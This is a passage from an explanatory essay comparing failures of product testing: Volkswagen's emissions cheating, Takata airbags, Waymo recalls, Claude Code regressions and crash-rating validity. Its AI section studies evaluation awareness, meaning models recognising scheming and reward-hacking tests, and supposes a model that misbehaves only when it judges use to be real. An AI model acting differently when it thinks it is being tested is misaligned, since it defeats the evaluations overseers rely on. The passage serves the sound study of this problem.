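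The software therefore treated every trip as a test until the driving pattern showed otherwise. This is the safer default for a company that wants to cheat, because a car that switches to its road settings in the laboratory fails the test, while keeping its emissions low for too long on the road attracts no attention.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still during a test on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the new software in cars already on the road, telling regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

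### Three cars on California's roads

European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how diesels performed under the stricter American limits, and hired West Virginia University to measure their emissions. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report an award of about $69,000, far less than the cost of SHRP 2.

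*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars fitted with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust continuously as the car moves. The researchers drove five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, a mountain road with a climb of about 1,000 metres, and the city streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Because they chose the routes and did the driving, this was an instrumented-vehicle study but not a naturalistic one. The drivers knew they were running a test, but this mattered little because only the engine software had to classify the drive as ordinary.

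The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the FTP-75 cycle in its own laboratory. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst performers, A and B, as Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx control | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the five road routes |
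|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Urea injection | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Innocent explanations did not account for the high NOx emissions on the road. None of the cars had a fault code. Their engines were warm at the start of the road tests, which should have meant less NOx than after the cold start in the laboratory. The team also checked its portable analyser against the laboratory's instruments. Car A emitted 19 to 90% more NOx while it was burning soot out of its filter, but this was far too small an increase to explain a fifteenfold excess. Driving style did not explain it either. Car A also emitted at least 15 times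 the limit on the downtown Los Angeles route, which followed, with small changes, the streets on which engineers had based the original American test cycle.

Car B also made a trip of about 2,500 miles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit over the trip, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 75 mph. Researchers who measured it only on a level motorway might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

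Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Their measurements showed a large gap between laboratory and road results, but not its cause. California's regulator, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran its own further tests. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and for more than a year the company offered false explanations and supposed fixes.

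The EPA issued Volkswagen a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the first of these cars had passed every official test about six years before the notice. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives their NOx emissions in normal driving as up to 40 times the standard.

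### Europe's road test

When the West Virginia team reported its results in 2014, a European Commission working group was already considering two ways to make tests harder to anticipate, either generating a random speed profile for each laboratory test or measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. The European Union chose the road test, known as Real Driving Emissions, and applied it to new models from September 2017, alongside the laboratory test. The test is a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, divided between town, country and motorway. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions on the road of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, later reduced to about 1.5 times.

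A road test has no single speed profile for the software to match, and it can last long enough to reveal software that relies on a timer instead. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned out its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the 20-minute European laboratory cycle. They regard this timer as a defeat device, the legal term for a control that undermines the emissions system outside the test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels had any mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

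But the rules for the road test still set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a carmaker can design for those limits too. ICCT (2019) reports on two cars whose emissions rose sharply after small changes in air temperature and during routine city driving. Their emission controls also seemed to depend on how long the test lasted and how the testers had prepared the car. A road test in mild weather would miss a control that weakens in the cold.

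### Tuning to a test and cheating on it

Carmakers have long designed vehicles with tests in mind. The SUVs with a stronger front corner on the driver's side were reinforced for a crash test, but that corner is just as strong in a real crash. Volkswagen's emission controls worked during the test, but the software weakened them when the test was over.

US law defines a defeat device as a control that makes the emissions system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, whether or not the control detects a test. The law makes exceptions if the official test already includes those conditions, or if the carmaker needs the control to start the engine or to prevent damage or an accident. ICCT (2016) calls the conditions for an exemption effectively identical in Europe, but American rules require carmakers to list and justify every such control when they apply for approval.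 Volkswagen did not disclose its test-detection software in its applications.

A General Motors case from the 1990s falls between ordinary tuning and Volkswagen's fraud. Some Cadillacs tended to stall, so the company enriched the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, but official tests missed the excess because they were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Contag and colleagues count this as a defeat device, although it also solved a real engineering problem. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught.

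Regulators can expose a control like the Cadillac's by running the test with the air conditioning on, as they now do in one American test cycle. But adding another laboratory test cycle would not have stopped Volkswagen for long, because its engineers could have stored another pair of curves. Contag and colleagues found that the number of stored pairs grew over the years from none to five and then seven.

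### Whether AI models can tell a test from real use

AI developers have to consider evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without ever thinking about it. It may also mention the test in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and then behave as it would have anyway. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether a model can recognise a test, whether it mentions it and whether it acts differently as a result.

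Williams and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. To measure stated awareness, they used an automated monitor to search the model's reasoning for remarks that somebody was testing its conduct. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how overseers would judge the work. The tests included some for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves, and some for reward hacking, in which it cheats to get a good score.

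| Measure | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9 to 100%, for every kind of test | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's conduct | 26.8% in scheming tests, 1.2% in reward-hacking tests | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 62 to 76% in scheming and reward-hacking tests | 0.12% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because they involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

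Such accuracy is worrying because it could let a model's misbehaviour go undetected in tests. Suppose a model misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, and judged as accurately as the separate copy did. It would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in no more than 1.1% of tests. Like Volkswagen's original software, it would sometimes behave well in ordinary use because it mistook that use for a test.

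Nothing in these figures suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves like that. The separate copy saw the finished transcript and was asked a direct question, while a model in the middle of a task may never assess whether the task is real. The range of 98.9 to 100% therefore measures how often GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when prompted, and probably overstates how often it notices unprompted. Stated awareness probably understates this, because a model can notice something without writing it down. In the scheming tests, the true rate of noticing could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the transcripts.

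The kind of test also affects whether the model remarks that its conduct is being tested. The separate copy recognised mathematics and programming tests as easily as scheming tests, but the monitor found no such remarks in the mathematics and programming tests. This is unsurprising, because a competition problem looks like a test of mathematics rather than honesty.

Developers can make tests much harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams and colleagues also applied their measures to replayed conversations, which they call simulated deployments, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to recognise conventional tests largely because of how people write them.

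### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour. A careful driver may drive the same way with an examiner in the car, and a model has little reason to solve a competition problem differently just because it knows the source. If a model behaves well for reasons that hold everywhere, its behaviour in a test it recognises will match its behaviour elsewhere. A test result can therefore be valid even if the model recognises tests nearly 100% of the time.

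Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues' graders examined cases where GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test or contained metagaming. They judged that this had influenced the model's decisions more often in scheming and reward-hacking tests than in simulated deployments. This evidence is fairly weak because the graders had to infer the influence from written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined the decision.

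An experiment gives stronger evidence, because it can change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the scheming tests that OpenAI used, reports such evidence. In the models studied, awareness of being evaluated reduced covert misbehaviour and unawareness increased it. Tests that those models recognised would therefore have made them look better behaved than they were. The size of the effect may differ in current models and between kinds of misbehaviour.

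Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse. A model that thinks a contrived scenario is fictional might do something it would refuse to do if it thought real people would suffer. A tester who sees signs of awareness therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

Test awareness also complicates comparisons between models. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor did, the test results alone cannot show whether it behaves better in general or only recognises tests more often.

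The West Virginia team could compare the same car on the rollers and on the road. The closest equivalent for a model is to give it the same task with and without the signs of a test. Developers can do this fairly easily for everyday requests by replaying conversations. It is much harder for the situations that scheming tests cover, such as a chance for the model to disable its own monitoring, because ordinary users seldom create them and developers have few real examples to copy.

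### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

People at Volkswagen decided to deceive regulators, wrote software to do it and improved that software when it caused breakdowns. An AI model learns to recognise tests during training, without anyone having to program it to do so. This is probably because its training text includes exams, benchmarks and discussions of AI testing, and because many of its training tasks resemble tests. A developer can therefore release a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use without intending or knowing it. Checking whether the developer is honest would not reveal this problem, though it would have been enough to reveal the deception at Volkswagen.

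The cause is also harder to find and remove in an AI model than in engine software. Once Contag and colleagues knew what Volkswagen's routine looked like, they could search 926 versions of engine software for it automatically, and they found a likely defeat device in 406. They could also read the curves in the software and identify the test cycles that most of them matched. Volkswagen's software could use only the signs that engineers had programmed into it, so a road test with none of those signs would expose it. An AI model has no list of cues that an inspector can read. If a tester removes the exam-style wording and the file called "solution.py", the model may still recognise the test from something the tester has not noticed.

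## Products and surroundings that change after the test

A test covers one version of a product, in one setting, at one time. Even the result of an honest, realistic test goes out of date when parts age, the maker changes the software or road conditions change. Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata failed because they aged, and investigators took more than a decade to find the cause.

### Takata's ageing airbags

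An airbag fills with gas from an inflator, a small steel container of solid propellant. In a crash, an igniter lights a booster propellant, which lights the main propellant. The manufacturer presses the main propellant into tablets or wafers that burn from the outside inward, releasing gas at a controlled rate. From about 2000, Takata based this propellant on ammonium nitrate, which is sensitive to moisture. Years later, some of these inflators burst in crashes and threw steel fragments at the people in the car.

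*Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D.*, written for NHTSA, reviews the work of several laboratories and describes how the damage develops. Moist air seeps past the inflator's seals. For years, the booster absorbs most of the water and protects the main propellant, until water makes up about 2% of the booster's weight. On hot days, the booster also releases water, and the main propellant absorbs some of it. Once the main propellant contains more than about 0.1 to 0.2% water, daily heating and cooling make its small grains merge into larger ones, leaving pores between them. When the airbag fires, hot gas enters the pores and much of the propellant burns at once. The pressure peaks at about 400 times atmospheric pressure in a sound inflator but can reach 800 to 1,000 times in a damaged one, which is enough to burst the steel.

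Moisture alone does not cause this. Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report*, commissioned by ten carmakers, found that three factors had to be present together, including long exposure to repeated heating in moist conditions. The danger therefore depends on where a car has spent its life. The engineering company Exponent, which Honda hired, modelled the type of inflator that burst most often and estimated how long it would take to become dangerous:

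| City | Years until a risk of rupture |
|---|---|
| Miami | 8.3 |
| Houston | 9.0 |
| Phoenix | 11.8 |
| Washington, DC | 12.6 |
| Detroit | 14.5 |
| Denver | 19.1 |

In the hot, humid states, ruptures of this type first appeared in the ninth year, which fits the model well. The figures for cooler places were harder to check because the oldest of these inflators were only about 16 years old in 2016. Blomquist put the range for the coolest zone at 15 to 25 years, and NHTSA put it at 15 to 20.

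TK Holdings (2016), Takata's American subsidiary, gave NHTSA a history of the inflator investigation. An inflator burst in Switzerland in 2003, and Takata concluded that it contained too much propellant. After three more ruptures came to light in 2007, its engineers suspected that propellant had picked up moisture in the factory, and they recommended a limited recall in 2008. Further ruptures did not fit the moisture theory, and in 2009 the engineers blamed a press that had not compacted the propellant enough. Outside experts reviewed the matter in 2010 and found nothing to contradict the engineers. NHTSA also examined the first two recalls and closed its own investigation that year.

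These explanations were partly right. Blomquist divides the faulty inflators into two groups. The first had manufacturing faults, and carmakers recalled all of them. Takata appears to have made the second group as intended, and those inflators passed every factory test, but they could not withstand ordinary weather. No inflator in the second group had burst before it was about 7.5 years old. The manufacturing faults therefore gave investigators a plausible cause before many of the other inflators were old enough to fail. Takata dates the first rupture in the second group to August 2013, and NHTSA announced its conclusion about the cause in May 2016.

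Takata's conduct also contributed to the delay. In a 2015 settlement, the company admitted that it had not notified NHTSA of the defect as the law required, and NHTSA found that its test reports had contained "selective, incomplete, or inaccurate data". Takata's lawyers wrote the company's history, which naturally stresses how hard the problem was. But independent laboratories agree about the cause, and even honest reports of the standard tests would probably not have revealed it.

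### Why tests of new inflators missed the fault

Carmakers required Takata to test how new inflators would age by repeatedly heating and cooling them, which was meant to simulate years of weather. In 2015, the German research organisation Fraunhofer compared inflators that had been through these tests with others taken from cars in Florida. The main propellant in the tested inflators contained only 50 to 60% as much moisture as the propellant in the Florida inflators.

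The tests had helped to dry the inflators. When a hot inflator goes into a cold chamber, the pressure inside falls and the inflator draws in cold air, which holds very little water. Takata calculated that real use moves nearly 40 times as much water into an inflator over its life as the tests did.

The speed of the tests was another problem. Fraunhofer tried to reproduce the damage by adding moisture to propellant wafers and heating and cooling them rapidly. This damaged the surface of the wafers but not the core, whereas wafers from old cars had damage in both. Fraunhofer thought that the rapid changes had not given the moisture time to reach the middle. An engineer who squeezes ten years of temperature changes into a few weeks assumes that shortening the time between them does not affect the damage.

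Takata had also used helium to check every inflator for leaks before it left the factory. When investigators repeated this check on 50 inflators from old cars, three leaked more than the limit. The original results may have been correct when the seals were new, though Blomquist thought the later leaks cast doubt on the method.

More early field data would not have solved the problem either, because the failure rate rises with age. Ten million inflators that worked perfectly for five years would provide almost no evidence about the ninth year. Testing old parts is much more informative. Fraunhofer burned propellant from 20 inflators from south Florida and found signs of damage in about 80% of those made in 2002, about 30% of those made in 2004, and none of those made in 2006 or later. The sample was small, but testing it revealed the trend without relying on crashes. By March 2016, Takata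 had test-fired more than 220,000 inflators returned from the field.

Knowing that age was the problem also changed the repairs. Takata and the carmakers could not make enough inflators of a safer design, so as a temporary measure NHTSA allowed some owners to receive new inflators with the same defect. Even with the defect, a new inflator would be safe for several years, which made it better than an old one that might already be dangerous.

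### Waymo's cars and school buses

Propellant takes years to decay, but a software update can change a whole fleet within days. It can be hard to tell whether an update has fixed a fault, as with Waymo's robotaxis.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which it signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

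In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that in some circumstances a car that had stopped for a school bus would set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. A rule that makes sense for an ambulance or a city bus thus led the car to drive on when it should have stayed stopped for a school bus.

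The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Waymo had driven its first 100 million miles by July, before the first affected release, so those miles provided no direct evidence about it. Schools also reopened at about the time of the August release, and the cars began to meet far more buses. This could have exposed an older fault, so the timing alone does not prove that the August software introduced the fault.

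Much of the evidence came from cameras that Austin's school district had installed to catch human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Drivers had been illegally passing stopped buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year, a figure that has since fallen to a little over 7,000. The same cameras recorded Waymo's cars. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo dated 24 November, refers to 19 documented cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more cases.

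Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. By 20 November, the district had counted five more violations, and it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Waymo refused. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software. But the district also reported at least three incidents after the 17th, when every affected car had the new version.

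Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, three weeks after it had finished updating them. Waymo owned the cars, so no customers had to take them to a garage, as they usually do in a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

Early that month, Austin's school district had also let Waymo test its cars in a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and the district says its staff did everything Waymo asked. Two or three more violations followed. The session could show whether the cars recognised different kinds of bus, but a parking lot lacks the traffic of a busy street, which may have mattered for a car that had to judge whether it was holding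 up other vehicles.

The best-documented violation happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students on a wide street, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

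The car's software had stopped correctly and sent Waymo's remote staff the right question. A test of the software alone could therefore have found no fault, and a better rule about blocking buses would not have prevented the mistake. Waymo's service on the street includes its remote staff, as San Francisco's power cut had shown three weeks earlier. By mid-January, the Austin district had counted 24 violations.

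### How to tell whether the fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 of the cars to decide whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden.

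A majority after the fix sounds damning, but the period after it was also much longer. Between the August release and the fix there were 89 days, and between the fix and the opening of the query there were 354. If the cars had gone on passing buses at exactly the same rate throughout, the share after the fix would have been:

354 ÷ (89 + 354) = 80%

If the true share were 60%, the daily rate would have fallen by about 62%. School holidays and changes in fleet size would alter these figures, and NHTSA may have counted incidents from a different period. Most incidents happened after the update, so it did not eliminate the problem, but that majority cannot show whether the update reduced it.

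Waymo's reply has similar limits. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. This is consistent with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened in the winter. The lack of citations may mean that further changes worked, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera, a police officer or another witness records what it did.

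Waymo also said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Even if correct, that figure does not measure how often the cars pass school buses illegally. A car that is very good at avoiding pedestrians may still do this, and the law exists partly because a child may step out from behind the bus when a driver has little time to react. A fair comparison with human drivers also requires the number of times each group met a stopped school bus, which the published figures do not include.

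### Closed freeway lanes

Road conditions can also change while the car stays the same. A ramp that was open when a robotaxi last used it may be closed for overnight repairs, with workers standing in the lane.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026. In April and May, its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area had driven past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Similar incidents happened that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

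California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the country. A new recall in November covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents these incidents, though engineers have not yet solved the problem. But a good record during the ban will provide no evidence that the cars can handle a closed lane when they return.

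### Changes around an AI model

Unlike propellant, which decays, an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same until the developer replaces them. But users interact with a system that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions the developer gives the model), tools, default settings and software that stores the conversation. Developers can change any of these without releasing a new model.

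In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, each meant as an improvement:

| Change | Dates | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
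| The software began to clear old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug made it do so again at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| A new line in the system prompt told Claude to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly lower performance and much shorter waits. The company thought this was a good tradeoff, but many users disagreed. Users could switch back to more reasoning, but most stayed with the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

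The bug in the second change appeared only if someone left a session for more than an hour and then returned, which users do constantly but testers may not. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Some staff were using an internal version with an experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code, with all the related code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

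Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model passes about half of 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by about two percentage points. A small average loss can also hide a larger one for people who do a particular kind of work.

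The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It says that specific, repeatable examples from users made the repairs possible. The changes never affected the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so an outside evaluator who tested the same Claude model through that interface would have found none of these problems.

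Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. Having staff use the public version is probably the most useful of these measures against bugs like the second one, because it can reveal bugs that nobody thought to test for.

A product can also change for some users and not others. ChatGPT's memory carries information about a person from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that memory had in some cases made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o more sycophantic, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. A tester with a new account has no such history and would not see this effect.

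### Variation within one deployment

Changes like these make it hard to give a deployed model a single failure rate. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from four successive OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared how much the rate varied while one model was in service with how much it changed when the next model replaced it.

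The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in one week and 20 times in another, and the next model averages 15. The new model would look worse to a developer who compared it with the first week and better to one who compared it with the second.

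The pattern reversed for the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, where rates moved more between models than within a deployment. A new model can therefore still cause a big jump in a particular kind of misbehaviour, so the result does not justify testing new models less carefully.

Williams and colleagues also warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so the variation does not show that the models themselves were unstable. Chance may have contributed too. The sample averages roughly 40,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about four times a week. It could easily appear twice in one week and six times in the next with no change in the product.

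People's requests also change with the seasons, world events and new tools that connect a model to other services. To isolate this effect, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations from its own period in service and to older ones from the time of GPT-5.2. The rates of misbehaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. That is a moderate difference for a few months of ordinary change, but the researchers caution that the difference may not stay moderate when a model gains an ability that the old conversations never used.

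## What field records miss and what controlled tests get right

Crash tests have missed many failures, but cars that do well in them tend to protect people better on the road. The evidence for this comes from crash records, which also have serious faults.

### Do better test results mean fewer deaths?

IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, after crash records revealed a gap in its older tests. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) checked whether the new ratings predicted deaths. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

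Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. The risk fell as the rating rose, as it should if the test measures something that matters in real crashes.

The 12% is an average over all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal databases cannot single out small overlap crashes, and argues that the benefit in those crashes is probably much larger. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of frontal deaths and the rating mattered only in those crashes, a good design would have to prevent about half of the deaths in them. With NHTSA's lower estimate of 14%, it would have to prevent 86%, which is hard to believe. The stronger structures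 probably help in other frontal crashes too, or good-rated cars are better in ways the adjustments missed.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the effect of five IIHS crash tests together. They used this formula, in which E is the reduction in the death rate for good-rated cars:

Lives saved = deaths × E × (share rated good now − share at the start) ÷ (1 − E × share rated good now)

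Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people die in a year, E is 20%, and the share of good-rated cars has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 195 lives saved. Schumacher and colleagues estimate the actual total at 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, about half of them from the older 40% overlap test. This total is probably too high. The formula assumes that the share of good-rated cars would never have risen without the tests, but carmakers would surely have made some improvements anyway, and IIHS was assessing its own programme.

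The field evidence for AEB is stronger. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 42% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

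PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, compared these crashes with track test results. In one test, a car traveling at 45 mph approaches another traveling at 20 mph and has to brake by itself. Models that failed this test also prevented fewer crashes on the road than the average model with automatic emergency braking. This suggests the test measures something useful, although models with no recorded result did better than average. PARTS advises caution about that group because results could be missing for many reasons.

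### Causes that only a test can separate

The PARTS data show that AEB is about 4% less effective for every additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. But a heavy pickup also differs from a small car in its shape, its brakes and how its owner uses it, and PARTS could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of weight. In a controlled test, an engineer can change only the weight by loading one pickup with sandbags and repeating the same stop.

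PARTS also had no record of whether drivers had switched a system off. Cars whose only lane-keeping feature was a warning left the road 2% less often than cars with no such feature, a difference that chance could explain. The warning may be ineffective, or drivers may have turned it off because it annoyed them. Carmakers need to know which, because the remedies differ. A track test can measure how well the warning works when it is on, while the crash data measure its effect as people use it.

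Tests can also find a hazard whose effect on deaths would be hard to detect. IIHS crashed seven SUVs and discovered that some had a weak front corner on the passenger's side. Schumacher and colleagues attribute only 185 of more than 48,000 lives saved to the passenger-side test that followed. An analyst probably would not have found a difference that small in crash records, and the evidence would have had to come from people's deaths.

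### Induced exposure

PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it used induced exposure, a method also used in the studies of ABS and pedestrian braking. This method uses crashes that a device should not affect as a substitute for mileage. For AEB, PARTS used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, because a car's own AEB should not determine whether the driver behind it stops in time.

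In this invented example, the cars with AEB cover twice as many miles as the cars without it, but the analyst does not know that:

| Type of crash | Cars without AEB | Cars with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead | 200 | 320 |
| Being hit from behind | 100 | 200 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 50 | 60 |

Judged by the first row alone, AEB seems to cause 60% more crashes. Crashes from behind correct for the extra driving:

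(320 ÷ 200) ÷ (200 ÷ 100) = 0.80, a reduction of 20%

Now suppose that the analyst uses pedestrian crashes as the comparison group, without realising that this system also brakes for pedestrians:

(320 ÷ 60) ÷ (200 ÷ 50) = 1.33, an increase of 33%

The device has prevented 20% of the crashes with cars ahead and 40% of those with pedestrians, so using the pedestrian crashes as the baseline makes a useful system look harmful. An analyst can't detect this mistake from the calculation alone, and has to know enough about how the device works to choose a baseline of crashes it doesn't affect.

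Even a sensible choice can be slightly wrong. The 32% reduction that Evans found for ABS on wet roads came from comparing crashes into the car ahead with side impacts. When he compared them with being hit from behind, the reduction was 48%, because ABS had also made those crashes about 30% more likely:

0.68 ÷ 1.30 = 0.52, a reduction of 48%

AEB could have the same side effect. If it made cars 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in the PARTS study would be 44%, not 49%. The study cites research using actual mileage that supports its choice of comparison group, so a large error is unlikely for ordinary cars.

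*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used mileage data to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often and hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Induced exposure estimates distance driven from crashes in which a car is hit from behind, so it would have underestimated how far Waymo's cars had driven and shown only an 85% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead.

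### Unreported crashes and uncounted miles

More than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those that injured someone, went unreported to the police, according to an estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite. Companies that run driverless cars have to report far more. Until June 2025, NHTSA required them to report any physical contact, however slight.

To make a fair comparison, the three researchers took 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of those, such as one in which the arm of a parking gate struck a car. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them.

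ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars. Carrier Management (2026) gives the distance driven as about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, so the human rate must have been about 4 per million.

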